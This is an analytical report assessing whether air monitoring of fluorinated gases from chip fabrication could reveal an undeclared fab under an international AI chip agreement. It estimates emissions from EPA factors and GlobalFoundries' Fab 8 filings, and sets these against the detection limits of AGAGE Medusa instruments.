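# Could air monitoring reveal an undeclared chip factory? Fluorinated gases from semiconductor manufacturing

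## The question and the four gases

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on silicon wafers. Much of the work is laying thin films on the wafer and cutting patterns into them. Fabs use fluorinated gases for much of the cutting and for cleaning the machines afterwards, and some of the gas escapes with the exhaust. The four gases considered here are nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), carbon tetrafluoride (CF4), hexafluoroethane (C2F6) and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). They are strong greenhouse gases and last for centuries or far longer, so climate scientists already measure them at stations around the world.

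Such stations have sometimes detected emissions that nobody had reported, most famously of CFC-11, a banned foam-blowing gas, from eastern China. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit or track the production of AI chips. A state could cheat on such an agreement by building a fab without declaring it. Whether the stations would detect the fab depends mostly on how much gas it emits, how far the wind must carry the gas to reach a station, and how many other factories emit the same gas.

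### Why an agreement would have to look for hidden fabs

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well each side can tell whether the other complies. Most verification proposals therefore focus on hardware, because inspectors can count chips more easily than algorithms.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into three parts: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, monitoring every new chip, and finding chips that are already hidden. The parts depend on each other. If every new chip travels from a known fab to a monitored data centre, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. An undeclared fab would keep adding unregistered chips, so inspectors would have to keep searching.

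A hidden fab is also a longer-lasting problem than a hidden stock of chips. The notes to one draft treaty article, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, say that AI chips typically last only a few years, while manufacturing capacity can produce new ones for many years. The notes therefore recommend tighter restrictions on chip-making equipment than on chips. Another draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt production at any fab where tracking is not feasible. This would give a state that wants untracked chips a motive to hide the fab from the start.

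The fab need not be large. About 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, which the proposals often use as a unit of computing power, fit on one 300 mm wafer. A fab making 5,000 wafers a month would turn out 150,000 such chips a month if half of them worked. A hidden fab would probably use an older process, so suppose each chip did only a twentieth of an H100's work. That still comes to 90,000 H100-equivalents a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten already worry about hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000. (The sum is rough, and it ignores the specialised memory that the state would also have to find.)

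Nuclear arms control shows the risk of inspecting only what states declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how early safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Baker counts four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, none of which its ordinary procedures had found. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies; in Iraq, the IAEA had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

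A secret fab is unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that nobody can covertly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and too complex. The concentrated supply chain also makes a secret fab less likely. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three firms dominate the memory. But as better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous AI system needs, an agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller quantities of it, and a small, old-fashioned fab would become worth hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a fab would be easier to find than the data centres that mattered by then, and they expect the search for data centres to fail first. That is a good reason to rank fabs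 second, after data centres, but it is less reassuring about a state that can make its own chip-making machines and so would not need to buy from ASML.

### What the proposals rely on instead

Baker's three-part proposal is the most direct answer to the problem of undeclared fabs. States would look for secret construction with national technical means, which are satellites and other tools that a state can use without its rival's consent. Auditors would check fab suppliers' sales for machines or materials that no declared fab had bought. Inspectors would then settle suspicions about a particular site by demanding a visit, called a challenge inspection.

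Later proposals mostly add detail to this outline. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) add a register of production facilities, tracking of EUV machines and clean-room parts, and checks on the whereabouts of the hundreds to thousands of specialists with the relevant skills. They think a covert supply chain would be so hard to build that rules backed by whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one. They are less sure about tracking raw materials, which may not be specific enough to AI. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include customs data, payments to whistleblowers, and remote sensing of chip plants by their appearance and heat. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concentrate on data centres and rely on whistleblowers,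 interviews with staff, and intelligence work to find hidden ones.

None of these lists includes air sampling, and there seems to be no published assessment of it as a way to find fabs. The best evidence for this gap is Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, which categorizes the measures in eight proposals, none of which is air sampling. The physical detection category covers satellites, aircraft, electricity use, geophysical sensing and signal interception. The category for controls on new chips covers fab inspections, production tracking, export controls and financial intelligence.

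The omission is a little surprising, because the same literature describes a precedent. Baker discusses the network of 300 stations that monitors for nuclear tests. Some of its sensors detect acoustic waves and others collect airborne particles, and analysts use both to locate the explosion. Baker's own measures for undeclared fabs do not apply this idea.

There is a case for trying air monitoring. Every method on the lists has a known way round it, and Wasil and colleagues describe several: building underground to evade satellites, manufacturing locally to evade customs records, and keeping the organisation small to limit the number of possible whistleblowers. A fab that did all three would still have to vent its exhaust. The gas also crosses borders, so a neighbouring country can sample it without asking, which makes air monitoring a unilateral technique in the terms of Harack and colleagues.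 However, the operator can install better abatement equipment, which destroys fluorinated gases before release, and a fab that emits very little would escape this method too.

### Four gases and where they come from

| Gas | Use in a fab | Main other sources | Lifetime in the atmosphere (years) | Present baseline (ppt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF3 | Cleaning the chambers in which films grow | Display and solar-cell factories | about 500 | about 3 |
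| CF4 | Etching; also a by-product when other fluorinated gases break down | Aluminium smelters; rare-earth production | about 50,000 | about 90 |
| C2F6 | Etching; chamber cleaning, mainly in older lines | Aluminium smelters | about 10,000 | about 5 |
| SF6 | Etching | High-voltage switchgear; magnesium casting | about 1,000 (older estimates: 3,200) | about 12 |

The last column gives mole fractions. One part per trillion (ppt) is one molecule of the gas per trillion molecules of air. The baselines are round figures for the mid-2020s. For 2019, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported 85.5 ppt for CF4, 9.95 for SF6, 4.85 for C2F6 and 2.05 for NF3, and all four have risen since.

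NF3 and CF4 look like the most useful pair. Arnold, Manning and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, describe both as coming almost entirely from point sources in a few specialised industries. SF6 leaks from electrical equipment wherever there is a power grid, so one more source is hard to pick out. NF3 has the closest link to electronics. It breaks up into reactive fluorine, which strips silicon deposits off the walls of the manufacturing chamber. Manufacturers adopted it partly because it does this far more efficiently than C2F6. CF4 has more sources outside electronics. Aluminium smelters emit it when a smelting cell runs short of alumina, and there is evidence that rare-earth producers may also release substantial amounts.

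### Why a long lifetime helps and hurts

Far from any factory, the mole fraction of each gas in the air changes only slowly from year to year, and this level is called the baseline. When wind carries polluted air past a station, the mole fraction rises above the baseline, then falls back as the wind turns. The rise is called the enhancement, and it provides nearly all the information about nearby sources. Arnold and colleagues attribute it to regional emissions that have not yet mixed into the rest of the hemisphere, and they infer where those emissions came from by comparing enhancements in air that crossed different areas.

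The long lifetimes help because hardly any gas is lost on the way, although the plume gets weaker as it spreads. On a five-day journey, NF3 loses about 0.003% to chemical breakdown, and CF4 a hundredth of that. Arnold and colleagues switched off the parts of their weather model that handle chemistry and gas settling or washing out.

Almost all the CF4 that smelters released in the twentieth century is still in the air, and the baseline of 90 ppt amounts to some 1.4 million tonnes. GlobalFoundries' Fab 8 in Malta, New York, a large commercial fab, reported emitting about 9 tonnes of CF4 in 2024. Mixed through the whole atmosphere, that raises the baseline by about 0.0006 ppt, which is far too little to reveal a single fab. The accumulated CF4 also makes an enhancement above the baseline harder to measure. A rise of 0.1 ppt is about 3 percent of the baseline for NF3 but only about 0.1 percent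 for CF4, so an instrument has to be very steady to detect it in CF4.

Baselines are useful for working out how much the whole world emits. If the amount of a long-lived gas in the atmosphere grows by a certain number of tonnes in a year, the world's emissions that year were roughly that many tonnes. Scientists call an estimate that starts from air measurements a top-down estimate. A bottom-up inventory starts from how much aluminium factories made, how much gas they bought, and what share of it they probably released.

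Bottom-up and top-down estimates should agree, but for these gases they have not. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier work in which global bottom-up estimates for CF4 were as much as 50 percent lower than top-down ones, and the best bottom-up estimate for NF3 was only about 35 percent of the emissions inferred from air measurements. They attribute the discrepancy in electronics to factors outsiders cannot see, such as each company's recipes and whether abatement equipment works as well in practice as on paper. Anyone looking for a hidden fab by comparing the two kinds of estimate would have to account for the very wide gap that legal factories have already produced.

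### Four premises and three tasks

The case for air monitoring rests on four premises:

1. A fab releases enough gas, even after abatement.
2. Enough of that gas reaches a station to stand out from the baseline.
3. An inversion, a calculation that works back from enhancements and modelled winds to emissions, can locate the source.
4. Analysts can tell the source apart from declared fabs, display factories, smelters and everything else that emits the same gases.

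Whether each premise holds depends on the gas, the distance and the size of the fab. Detection just outside the fence poses different problems from detection 500 km away. The premises can also favour different gases. Fab 8 reported about 27 times as much CF4 as NF3 by weight, which favours CF4 if the amount released matters most, but NF3 has a low baseline and fewer other types of source.

Catching a cheat through air monitoring involves three separate tasks: noticing an excess of a gas, locating it and proving what caused it. Noticing an excess means finding that the air holds more of the gas than the declared sources can explain. Scientists did this for NF3 years ago, on a global scale, and still knew little about where the extra gas came from. Locating the excess takes an inversion and stations in the right places, and may narrow the source only to a province or a country. Proving the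 cause is harder still, because a newly found source of NF3 might be a display factory or a declared fab with a broken abatement unit. Even if it is an undeclared fab, the exhaust does not show whether the wafers carry AI chips or parts for washing machines, so someone has to inspect the site.

How much this matters depends on how the measurement would be used under the agreement. Baker notes that the IAEA's leads on secret sites, including satellite images, are typically only suggestive, and that it needs firmer evidence before it can confidently accuse a state. A station that narrowed the search to one province would prove nothing, but an intelligence agency could use the result to decide where to point its satellites, and it might help justify a challenge inspection.

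## How much gas a fab releases

An undeclared fab making 5,000 wafers a month could release from about 30 kg to more than 3 tonnes of CF4 a year, and from about 10 kg to 1 tonne of NF3. Nearly all of that spread comes from differences in abatement. With the abatement that GlobalFoundries reports for Fab 8, the fab would release about 1.7 tonnes of CF4 and 65 kg of NF3 a year.

These numbers are estimates, because US fabs calculate their emissions from the gas they use rather than measuring what leaves the chimney. The calculation starts with what happens to the gas inside the machines.

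### From the gas supply to the exhaust

To etch a pattern, a machine feeds fluorinated gas into a vacuum chamber holding the wafer and applies radio-frequency power. The power turns some of the gas into a plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive fragments. Fluorine atoms from the plasma combine with the exposed silicon to form another gas. A pump then draws the gases out of the chamber, including the original gas that did not break apart.

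The share of gas that never breaks apart depends on the gas. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes average values, called default factors, so that fabs can calculate emissions without testing every machine. In EPA's *Tables to 40 CFR 98, Subpart I, Effective on January 1, 2014* (2024), 65 percent of the CF4 that enters an etching chamber comes out unchanged, compared with 15 percent of the NF3. Fragments also recombine on the way out, often into CF4 because it is so stable. Most of the carbon-containing gases that fabs use for etching produce some CF4.

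Chamber cleaning uses the same chemistry with no wafer in the chamber. In remote plasma cleaning, a separate unit breaks up the NF3 before it reaches the chamber, and only 1.7 percent comes out as NF3. Cleaning with a plasma inside the chamber leaves a much larger share of the gas unreacted.

| Process (300 mm lines unless stated) | Gas fed in | Share that comes out unchanged | CF4 formed per kg of gas fed in |
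|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | CF4 | 65% | – |
| Etching | C2F6 | 80% | 0.21 kg |
| Etching | SF6 | 32% | 0.040 kg |
| Etching | NF3 | 15% | 0.046 kg |
| Remote plasma cleaning | NF3 | 1.7% | 0.075 kg |
| Plasma cleaning inside the chamber | NF3 | 23% | 0.037 kg |
| Plasma cleaning inside the chamber, 150 and 200 mm lines | C2F6 | 55% | 0.21 kg |

These factors applied to filings for 2024. The last row could matter for a hidden fab because a state that built one from second-hand machines might end up with old lines that clean with C2F6. More than half of that gas would reach the exhaust. Even a fab that never bought C2F6 would emit a little, because etching with CF4 produces about 0.08 kg of C2F6 per kg of CF4 used.

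### Abatement and the release formula

Abatement units usually stand close to the machines they serve. They heat the exhaust with a flame, an electric heater or a plasma until the fluorinated molecules break up, and then wash out the acid that forms. The US reporting rule for electronics factories, whose text J. J. Keller (2023) reproduces, combines the chemistry and the abatement in one formula:

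*release = gas used × share unchanged × (1 − share treated × destruction efficiency × uptime)*

By-products follow the same pattern:

*by-product release = gas used × by-product rate × (1 − share treated × destruction efficiency × uptime)*

The gas used is the amount the fab bought during the year, corrected for changes in stock and for gas left in cylinders returned to the supplier. The share treated is the fraction of the gas that goes through machines with abatement units. Destruction efficiency is the fraction of the gas entering an abatement unit that the unit destroys. Uptime is the fraction of the machines' running time during which their abatement units are also running.

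Suppose a fab feeds 100 kg of CF4 into its etching machines. About 65 kg comes out unchanged. If every machine has an abatement unit that destroys 75 percent of the CF4 reaching it while running, and the units run 95 percent of the time, the fab releases 65 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.95), or about 19 kg, plus whatever CF4 forms as a by-product.

The 75 percent is EPA's default destruction efficiency for CF4 from etching. CF4 is the hardest of the four gases to destroy, for the same reason that it survives the plasma. The etching defaults for the other gases are 97 percent for C2F6 and SF6 and 96 percent for NF3. The default for NF3 from cleaning is 88 percent. A fab can use these values only if it certifies that its units can handle the gas and maintains them properly. Otherwise the rule sets the destruction efficiency to zero, even if the unit destroys some of the gas.

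When abatement units destroy nearly all the gas that reaches them, downtime can account for much of what a fab still releases. A unit that runs constantly and destroys 99 percent of a gas releases the remaining 1 percent. If the unit stops for 1 percent of the year, about 88 hours, while the machine it serves keeps running, the release roughly doubles. An operator can avoid this by wiring the machine to shut down whenever its abatement unit does, or by installing a spare unit.

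Abatement units may also perform worse in use than their certificates state. Vacuum pumps add nitrogen to the exhaust, and too much nitrogen cools the unit's hot zone and shortens the time each molecule spends there. In 2022 EPA proposed that fabs recalibrate the nitrogen flow indicators whenever they serviced a pump. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the trade body of US chipmakers, objected that this would cost about $40 million a year in labour and equipment, and that variations in the flow were too small to affect performance. A large site can have more than 2,000 abatement units and 4,000 pumps, so nobody is likely to check them all often.

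### What Fab 8 reported for 2024

GlobalFoundries reported that Fab 8 processed 22,234 square metres of silicon in 2024, about 93 percent of its capacity. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 0.0707 square metres, so the fab processed about 314,500 wafers, or 26,000 a month. Dividing the reported emissions by the number of wafers gives 29 g of CF4 and 1.1 g of NF3 per wafer.

| Gas | Reported release (tonnes) | Release per wafer (g) | Inferred release without abatement (tonnes) | Share destroyed |
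|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | 9.09 | 29 | 17 | 47% |
| NF3 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 94% |
| C2F6 | 0.082 | 0.26 | 2.7 | 97% |
| SF6 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 97% |

The last two columns are reconstructed by running the formula backwards, which is possible because GlobalFoundries used EPA's default factors throughout. For example, the fab reported 2.69 tonnes of CF4 from etching. If its units destroyed 75 percent of the CF4 that entered them, 10.8 tonnes must have entered. The other 6.4 tonnes of reported CF4 came from remote plasma cleaning, for which the company claimed no destruction, so the total before destruction would be about 17 tonnes.

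The reconstruction assumes that abatement covers practically all the gas for which the company claims destruction, and two checks support this. At 0.075 kg of CF4 per kg of NF3, the 6.4 tonnes of CF4 imply that the fab used about 85 tonnes of NF3 for remote plasma cleaning. Of this, 1.7 percent, or 1.45 tonnes, would come out unchanged, and units that destroyed 88 percent of it would let through 0.174 tonnes, the same amount that GlobalFoundries reported.

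The other check uses the fab-wide destruction efficiency, which the company gave as 0.71. This is an average over all the gases, weighted by their warming effect, and it appears to include the 57 tonnes of nitrous oxide that the fab does not treat. Weighting the reconstructed figures the same way also gives 0.71.

That 0.71 does not apply to each gas individually because, by the rule's accounting, Fab 8 destroys 94 percent of its NF3 but less than half of its CF4. Abatement therefore changes the mixture of gases released as well as the amount. It raises the fab's ratio of CF4 to NF3 emissions, by weight, from about 3 to 27.

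Fab 8 also lost about 4.7 tonnes of fluorinated heat-transfer fluids, the liquids that keep its machines at a steady temperature. One of them, perfluorotripropylamine, made up 2.1 tonnes, six times the fab's NF3 emissions. Fabs calculate these losses by adding up what they bought and subtracting what they still have or have sent away, so the figures do not depend on assumptions about a plasma. The fluids probably evaporate from cooling equipment rather than the process chambers, in which case better exhaust abatement would not stop them.

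### Why cleaning with NF3 accounts for most of the CF4

About 70 percent of Fab 8's reported CF4 comes from cleaning with NF3. NF3 contains no carbon, so the carbon must come from another source, possibly the film on the chamber walls, since some insulating films in modern chips contain carbon. Every 300 mm fab using the default method applies EPA's average factor of 0.075 to all its remote plasma cleaning, whichever films it removes. The factor for 150 and 200 mm lines is 0.015, a fifth as large.

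The Semiconductor Industry Association asked EPA to set the factor to zero when neither the gas nor the film contains carbon. The chemistry behind this request seems sound, at least for what happens inside the chamber. If Fab 8 cleaned off only carbon-free films, its true emissions could be closer to the 2.7 tonnes from etching than to the 9.1 tonnes it reported.

The abatement unit may be another source of carbon. Remote plasma cleaning turns NF3 into nitrogen and fluorine, and much of the fluorine leaves the chamber as F2. If the exhaust then enters an abatement unit that burns natural gas, the fluorine can react with methane in the fuel to form CF4. Fab 8 has units of this kind.

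In 2022 EPA proposed to count this CF4 separately. It assumed that each kilogram of NF3 used in remote plasma cleaning yields 0.5 kg of F2, and that each kilogram of F2 entering a fuel-fired unit yields 0.116 kg of CF4. The product is 0.058 kg of CF4 per kg of NF3, nearly as much as the old factor for the chamber. A fab could leave this CF4 out if it certified that its units converted less than 0.1 percent of the fluorine to CF4.

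Both numbers came from one confidential data set of 15 measurements by Edwards, a manufacturer of abatement units. The Semiconductor Industry Association disputed this evidence and wanted to see the data and procedures. It complained that the published laboratory tests used conditions not found in real fabs and measured fluorine with a device meant for workplace safety. It also worried that Edwards would find it easier than its competitors to show compliance. If the new factor was not withdrawn completely, the association wanted it to replace the old one so that fabs would not count the same CF4 twice.

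The association represents the companies that would have to report higher emissions, so it had a reason to look for faults. But 15 unpublished measurements are weak evidence for a number that can add tonnes to a fab's calculated emissions. The reaction is plausible, and the dispute is mainly about how much CF4 it produces in practice.

EPA went ahead with a modified version in 2024. The current factors, in eCFR's *Table I-4 to Subpart I of Part 98*, cut the CF4 from the chamber to 0.037 kg per kg of NF3 and add the 0.5 kg of F2. The choice of rule makes a large difference to Fab 8, even with exactly the same gas use and the same CF4 from etching:

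| Assumption about CF4 from cleaning with NF3 | Fab 8's total CF4 (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| No CF4 from the films or from the burners | 2.7 |
| Old factor, with units destroying 60 percent of this CF4 | 5.3 |
| Current factor, with burners that form no CF4 | 5.8 |
| CF4 from the burners only, as the industry preferred | 7.6 |
| Old factor with no destruction, as reported | 9.1 |
| Current factor plus CF4 from the burners | 10.8 |

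The 60 percent is the old default for such gases in units certified to destroy them. The rows that include the burners use the proposed 0.116 and assume that all cleaning exhaust goes through gas-fired units. True CF4 emissions could therefore be less than a third of the reported figure or somewhat above it. The NF3 estimate depends much less on this argument but has its own uncertainty. EPA proposed raising the default destruction efficiency for NF3 from cleaning to 96 percent, which would reduce Fab 8's total from 0.34 to about 0.23 tonnes.

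### Can anyone trust a calculated figure?

A filing based on default factors describes an average fab, which may not match the fab that filed it. The rule also allows stack testing, in which engineers measure the gases in a fab's chimneys for at least eight hours and derive factors specific to that fab. But according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, no US chip factory used stack testing for its filing between 2014, when the method became available, and 2022. GlobalFoundries did not use it for Fab 8 in 2024 either.

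Cost is one reason. Nine companies told the association that their 33 fabs had more than 250 chimneys that would need testing. The association estimated that a typical test would cost about $150,000 per site and a difficult one up to $700,000. Fabs also move so much air that the gases in a chimney may be too dilute for the standard infrared instruments to detect. The rule allows detection limits of up to 20 parts per billion for CF4 and NF3. For CF4, that is more than 200 times the level in ordinary outdoor air.

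When an instrument detects none of a gas, a fab must often assume that the gas is present at half the detection limit. In one example from the association, this assumption produced an estimate for one etching gas 15 times higher than the default method did. Stack testing could still be worthwhile for CF4, which fabs emit in larger quantities, but it would not necessarily improve every estimate.

The quantity of gas used is the most certain part of the calculation. GlobalFoundries has to divide its purchases among processes using a model that counts wafers and cleaning cycles. For the gas it checked, the model came within 1.65 percent of actual consumption. The emission factors are much less certain. The association notes that most measured factors for a single gas range from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the machine and the recipe. Some of this variation will average out in a fab with hundreds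 of machines, but not if most of them run similar recipes.

Reported emissions can be too high or too low. Fabs may overstate their emissions when they have working abatement units but do not subtract the gas those units destroy. In a survey by the association, 85 percent of fabs expected to claim default efficiencies less often if EPA required more paperwork. Fabs would understate their emissions if their units destroyed less gas than certified. Atmospheric measurements suggest that worldwide emissions of CF4 and NF3 exceed the calculated totals. For a single plant like Fab 8, it seems reasonable to treat the reported CF4 emissions as uncertain by a factor of two or three.

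### Whether Fab 8 is typical

EPA's *GHGRP Electronics Manufacturing* gives total emissions, measured by warming effect, for the 46 US electronics plants that reported in 2023. Converted to tonnes using the warming potentials in force at the time, the average plant's NF3 emissions were about 0.6 tonnes, nearly twice Fab 8's. Fab 8's emissions of the group of gases that includes CF4 and C2F6 had a warming effect about a quarter above the average.

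For SF6, by contrast, the average plant released about 0.7 tonnes, well over a hundred times as much as Fab 8. Some of the 46 plants make other devices, such as tiny mechanical sensors, and many of the chip factories are older than Fab 8. Still, Fab 8 is a bad guide to how much SF6 a hidden fab would emit.

An older set of emission factors, which EPA first published in 2010, gives a rough idea of what an old-fashioned fab might release. Factories used them to work out whether they were large enough to have to report, and they don't account for abatement. For each square metre of silicon, the factors are 0.9 kg of CF4, 1.0 kg of C2F6, 0.2 kg of SF6 and 0.04 kg of NF3. At those rates, a fab processing 60,000 wafers a year, each 300 mm across, would release 3.8 tonnes of CF4, 4.2 tonnes of C2F6, 0.85 tonnes of SF6 and 0.17 tonnes of NF3 annually.

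The CF4 figure is close to the 3.3 tonnes that Fab 8's filing implies for a fab of that size without abatement. The C2F6 figure is eight times higher than the filing implies and the NF3 figure six times lower, as expected from a time when many lines still cleaned with C2F6. Anyone looking for a fab built from old equipment should therefore measure C2F6 and SF6 as well as CF4 and NF3.

Leading-edge logic and memory fabs probably use more gas per wafer than Fab 8, because their wafers go through more rounds of etching and deposition. They are less relevant here, since a state would struggle to hide one. Fab 8's processes are several generations behind the most advanced ones, so it is a fair model for a fab that a state might be able to build in secret.

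### A small hidden fab

The table below scales Fab 8 down to 5,000 wafers a month. All figures are in kilograms a year.

| Abatement | CF4 | NF3 | C2F6 | SF6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,300 | 1,070 | 520 | 31 |
| As Fab 8 reported | 1,730 | 65 | 16 | 0.9 |
| 97 percent of every gas destroyed | 98 | 32 | 16 | 0.9 |
| 99 percent of every gas destroyed | 33 | 11 | 5 | 0.3 |

With the same abatement as Fab 8, the small fab would release about 200 g of CF4 and 7 g of NF3 an hour. Because of the uncertainty over cleaning, its CF4 emissions could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.1 tonnes a year.

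The last two rows describe a determined cheat who treats all the exhaust, including the CF4 from cleaning, and hardly ever lets an abatement unit stop. These rows are assumptions, not figures that a fab has reported. Raising abatement from Fab 8's level to 99 percent would cut CF4 emissions by a factor of about 50 but NF3 emissions by only a factor of six, because Fab 8 already destroys most of its NF3.

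Abatement equipment would not be a serious obstacle. GlobalFoundries lists more than 300 abatement units for etching and cleaning at Fab 8, so a fab a fifth of the size would need about 60 for similar coverage. These would cost little compared with the chipmaking machines, although one of the few manufacturers would have a record of the sale. The operator would also have to choose the right type. The small fab would use about 16 tonnes of NF3 a year for cleaning, and if EPA's disputed factors are correct, ordinary gas-fired units would turn the resulting fluorine into more than 900 kg of CF4 a year. Electrically heated units would avoid this because they burn no methane.

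Air monitoring would work best against a fab designed without it in mind, because the state might have installed no abatement, or only what safety required. Once an agreement included air monitoring, the builders of a new fab would have a good reason to spend more on abatement.

Emissions per chip are also small. If half of its chips work, the small fab would make 1.8 million working chips a year and release about one gram of CF4 for each. If only a tenth work, it would still make 360,000.

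A state might want far fewer chips, perhaps the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. If each chip did a twentieth of an H100's work, that would take 200,000 working chips, or about 6,700 wafers at the same 50 percent yield. The small fab could make those wafers in six weeks. A tiny fab making 560 wafers a month would need a year, and with Fab 8's abatement it would release only about 190 kg of CF4 and 7 kg of NF3 that year.

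### Whether US plants still have to report

The Fab 8 filing comes from the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which requires large emitters to submit figures for each plant every year. The programme still exists in law as of December 2026, but 2024 is the latest year for which EPA has required reports from chip factories. In September 2025 the agency proposed permanently ending the reporting obligation for 46 source categories (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). Under that proposal, no industry would have to submit data for 2025 (EPA, 2025).

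EPA has not finalised the proposal, but it has twice postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports, first from March to October 2026 and then, that October, to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026). The agency is still reconsidering the programme and may change the requirements before then. Meanwhile, some states are expanding their own reporting, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*.

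The delay also affects the dispute over CF4. According to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*, the revised factors first apply to reports for 2025. If those reports never appear, outsiders will not learn how many fabs have gas-fired units that EPA assumes produce CF4. An AI chip agreement that relied on air monitoring could not count on national programmes like this one for its list of known emissions. It would have to require each declared fab to report its gas use and abatement, preferably with some chimney measurements.

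## What a monitoring station could measure

In ordinary weather, one of today's best monitoring stations could detect Fab 8's CF4 in a single air sample from up to about 200 km away. For a fab making 5,000 wafers a month with the same abatement, the distance falls to about 40 km. NF3 would be detectable at only about a tenth of those distances. These estimates come from comparing how much a fab raises a gas's mole fraction at the station with the smallest rise the instrument can reliably measure.

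### How a Medusa works

Many of the best measurements come from the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network of mostly coastal and mountain stations. Its main instrument is the Medusa, which the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California developed with the University of Bristol. The University of Bristol's *Medusa system* describes how it processes an air sample of about two litres:

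1. Air from an inlet outside the station passes through two driers, which remove water vapour.
2. The dried air flows for about 20 minutes through a small, very cold trap. A porous material in the trap retains the trace gases, while most of the nitrogen and oxygen passes through.
3. Helium flushes out the remaining nitrogen, oxygen, argon and methane. The trap then warms up, and the trace gases move to a second, smaller trap, where another flush removes more of the unwanted gases.
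4. Sudden heating drives the trace gases out of the second trap and into a long, thin tube called a chromatography column. Each gas takes a different time to travel through it.
5. At the far end, a mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into charged fragments and measures how many there are of particular masses.

CF4 leaves the first trap before the other gases and goes through an extra column, which separates it from leftover air and krypton.

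The spectrometer's sensitivity drifts, so stations alternate between measuring outside air and measuring a standard, a tank of compressed air with known mole fractions. According to the Met Office's *Medusa-GCMS*, stations check their everyday standards once a week against tanks that Scripps fills, calibrates and sends to them. When a Scripps tank is almost empty, the station returns it so that Scripps can check whether its contents have changed.

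An error in a tank's assigned value would hardly affect the search for a fab, because it would change the baseline and the enhancement by the same percentage. But it could matter when analysts compare two stations that use different standards. *Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions*, by Püschel, Vojta and colleagues, combines data from AGAGE and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose CF4 scales differ by less than 0.1 percent. At the CF4 baseline, a difference of 0.1 percent would be 0.09 ppt, more than half of what Fab 8 would add 500 km away.

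Each run takes about an hour, so a Medusa that alternates between air and standard makes about 12 air measurements a day. The Medusa at the Taunus Observatory, on a mountain near Frankfurt, measures two air samples between standards and makes up to 14 a day (Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues, 2025, *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*). Each sample takes 20 minutes to collect, so the instrument collects air for less than five hours a day and misses any narrow plume that crosses the station only between samples.

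### Why CF4 and NF3 are hard to measure

CF4 and NF3 are the most volatile greenhouse gases after methane, according to Arnold and colleagues. NF3 boils at −129 °C, so the trap has to be extremely cold to retain it. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) gives a temperature of about −165 °C. At such temperatures the trap also collects some of the much more abundant gases in air. For every molecule of NF3, air contains roughly 300,000 krypton atoms and more than two billion argon atoms.

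Two litres of clean air contain only about 25 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of NF3. Carbon dioxide can interfere with the measurement, and some types of column lose part of the NF3. The original Medusa did not measure NF3. Arnold, Mühle and colleagues (*Automated measurement of nitrogen trifluoride in ambient air*, 2012) changed how the instrument separates the gases so that it could measure NF3 without making its other measurements worse.

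Laboratories usually make a calibration standard by adding a known amount of a gas to artificial air. Artificial air contains no krypton, so a Medusa may respond to it differently from real air. For NF3, Scripps therefore adds known amounts to real air. It has calibrated CF4 both ways, and the results agreed very closely.

### How small a rise is detectable

Precision is the scatter in the results when an instrument measures the same air repeatedly, usually given as one standard deviation in percent of the mole fraction. For CF4, AGAGE's typical precision was 0.15 percent in 2018, according to Prinn and colleagues. Püschel and colleagues still give that figure, and put C2F6 at 0.7 percent or better. The most recent figures for SF6 and NF3, about 0.3 and 1.5 percent, come from the Taunus Observatory (Engel and Meixner 2026, in *Climate Neutrality by 2050*). AGAGE's typical figures for those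 two gases in 2018 were 0.6 and 1 percent.

| Gas | Precision | Baseline (ppt) | One standard deviation (ppt) | Three standard deviations (ppt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | 0.15% | 90 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| C2F6 | 0.7% | 5 | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| SF6 | 0.3% | 12 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| NF3 | 1.5% | 4.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The NF3 baseline here is the mid-2025 level at Taunus. It is well above the round figure of 3 ppt in the earlier table of the four gases because NF3 levels are rising quickly and most of the sources are in the northern hemisphere.

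The last column gives a reasonable threshold for a single sample. A station that makes 12 measurements a day makes about 4,400 a year. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about 100 of those would exceed the baseline by more than two standard deviations even with no pollution, but only about six would exceed it by more than three. Six false alarms a year is tolerable if an alarm only prompts analysts to look at the next sample.

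CF4 measurements have by far the best precision in percentage terms but the worst in ppt. A rise of 0.2 ppt would be clear in C2F6 and just noticeable in NF3, but easy to miss in CF4.

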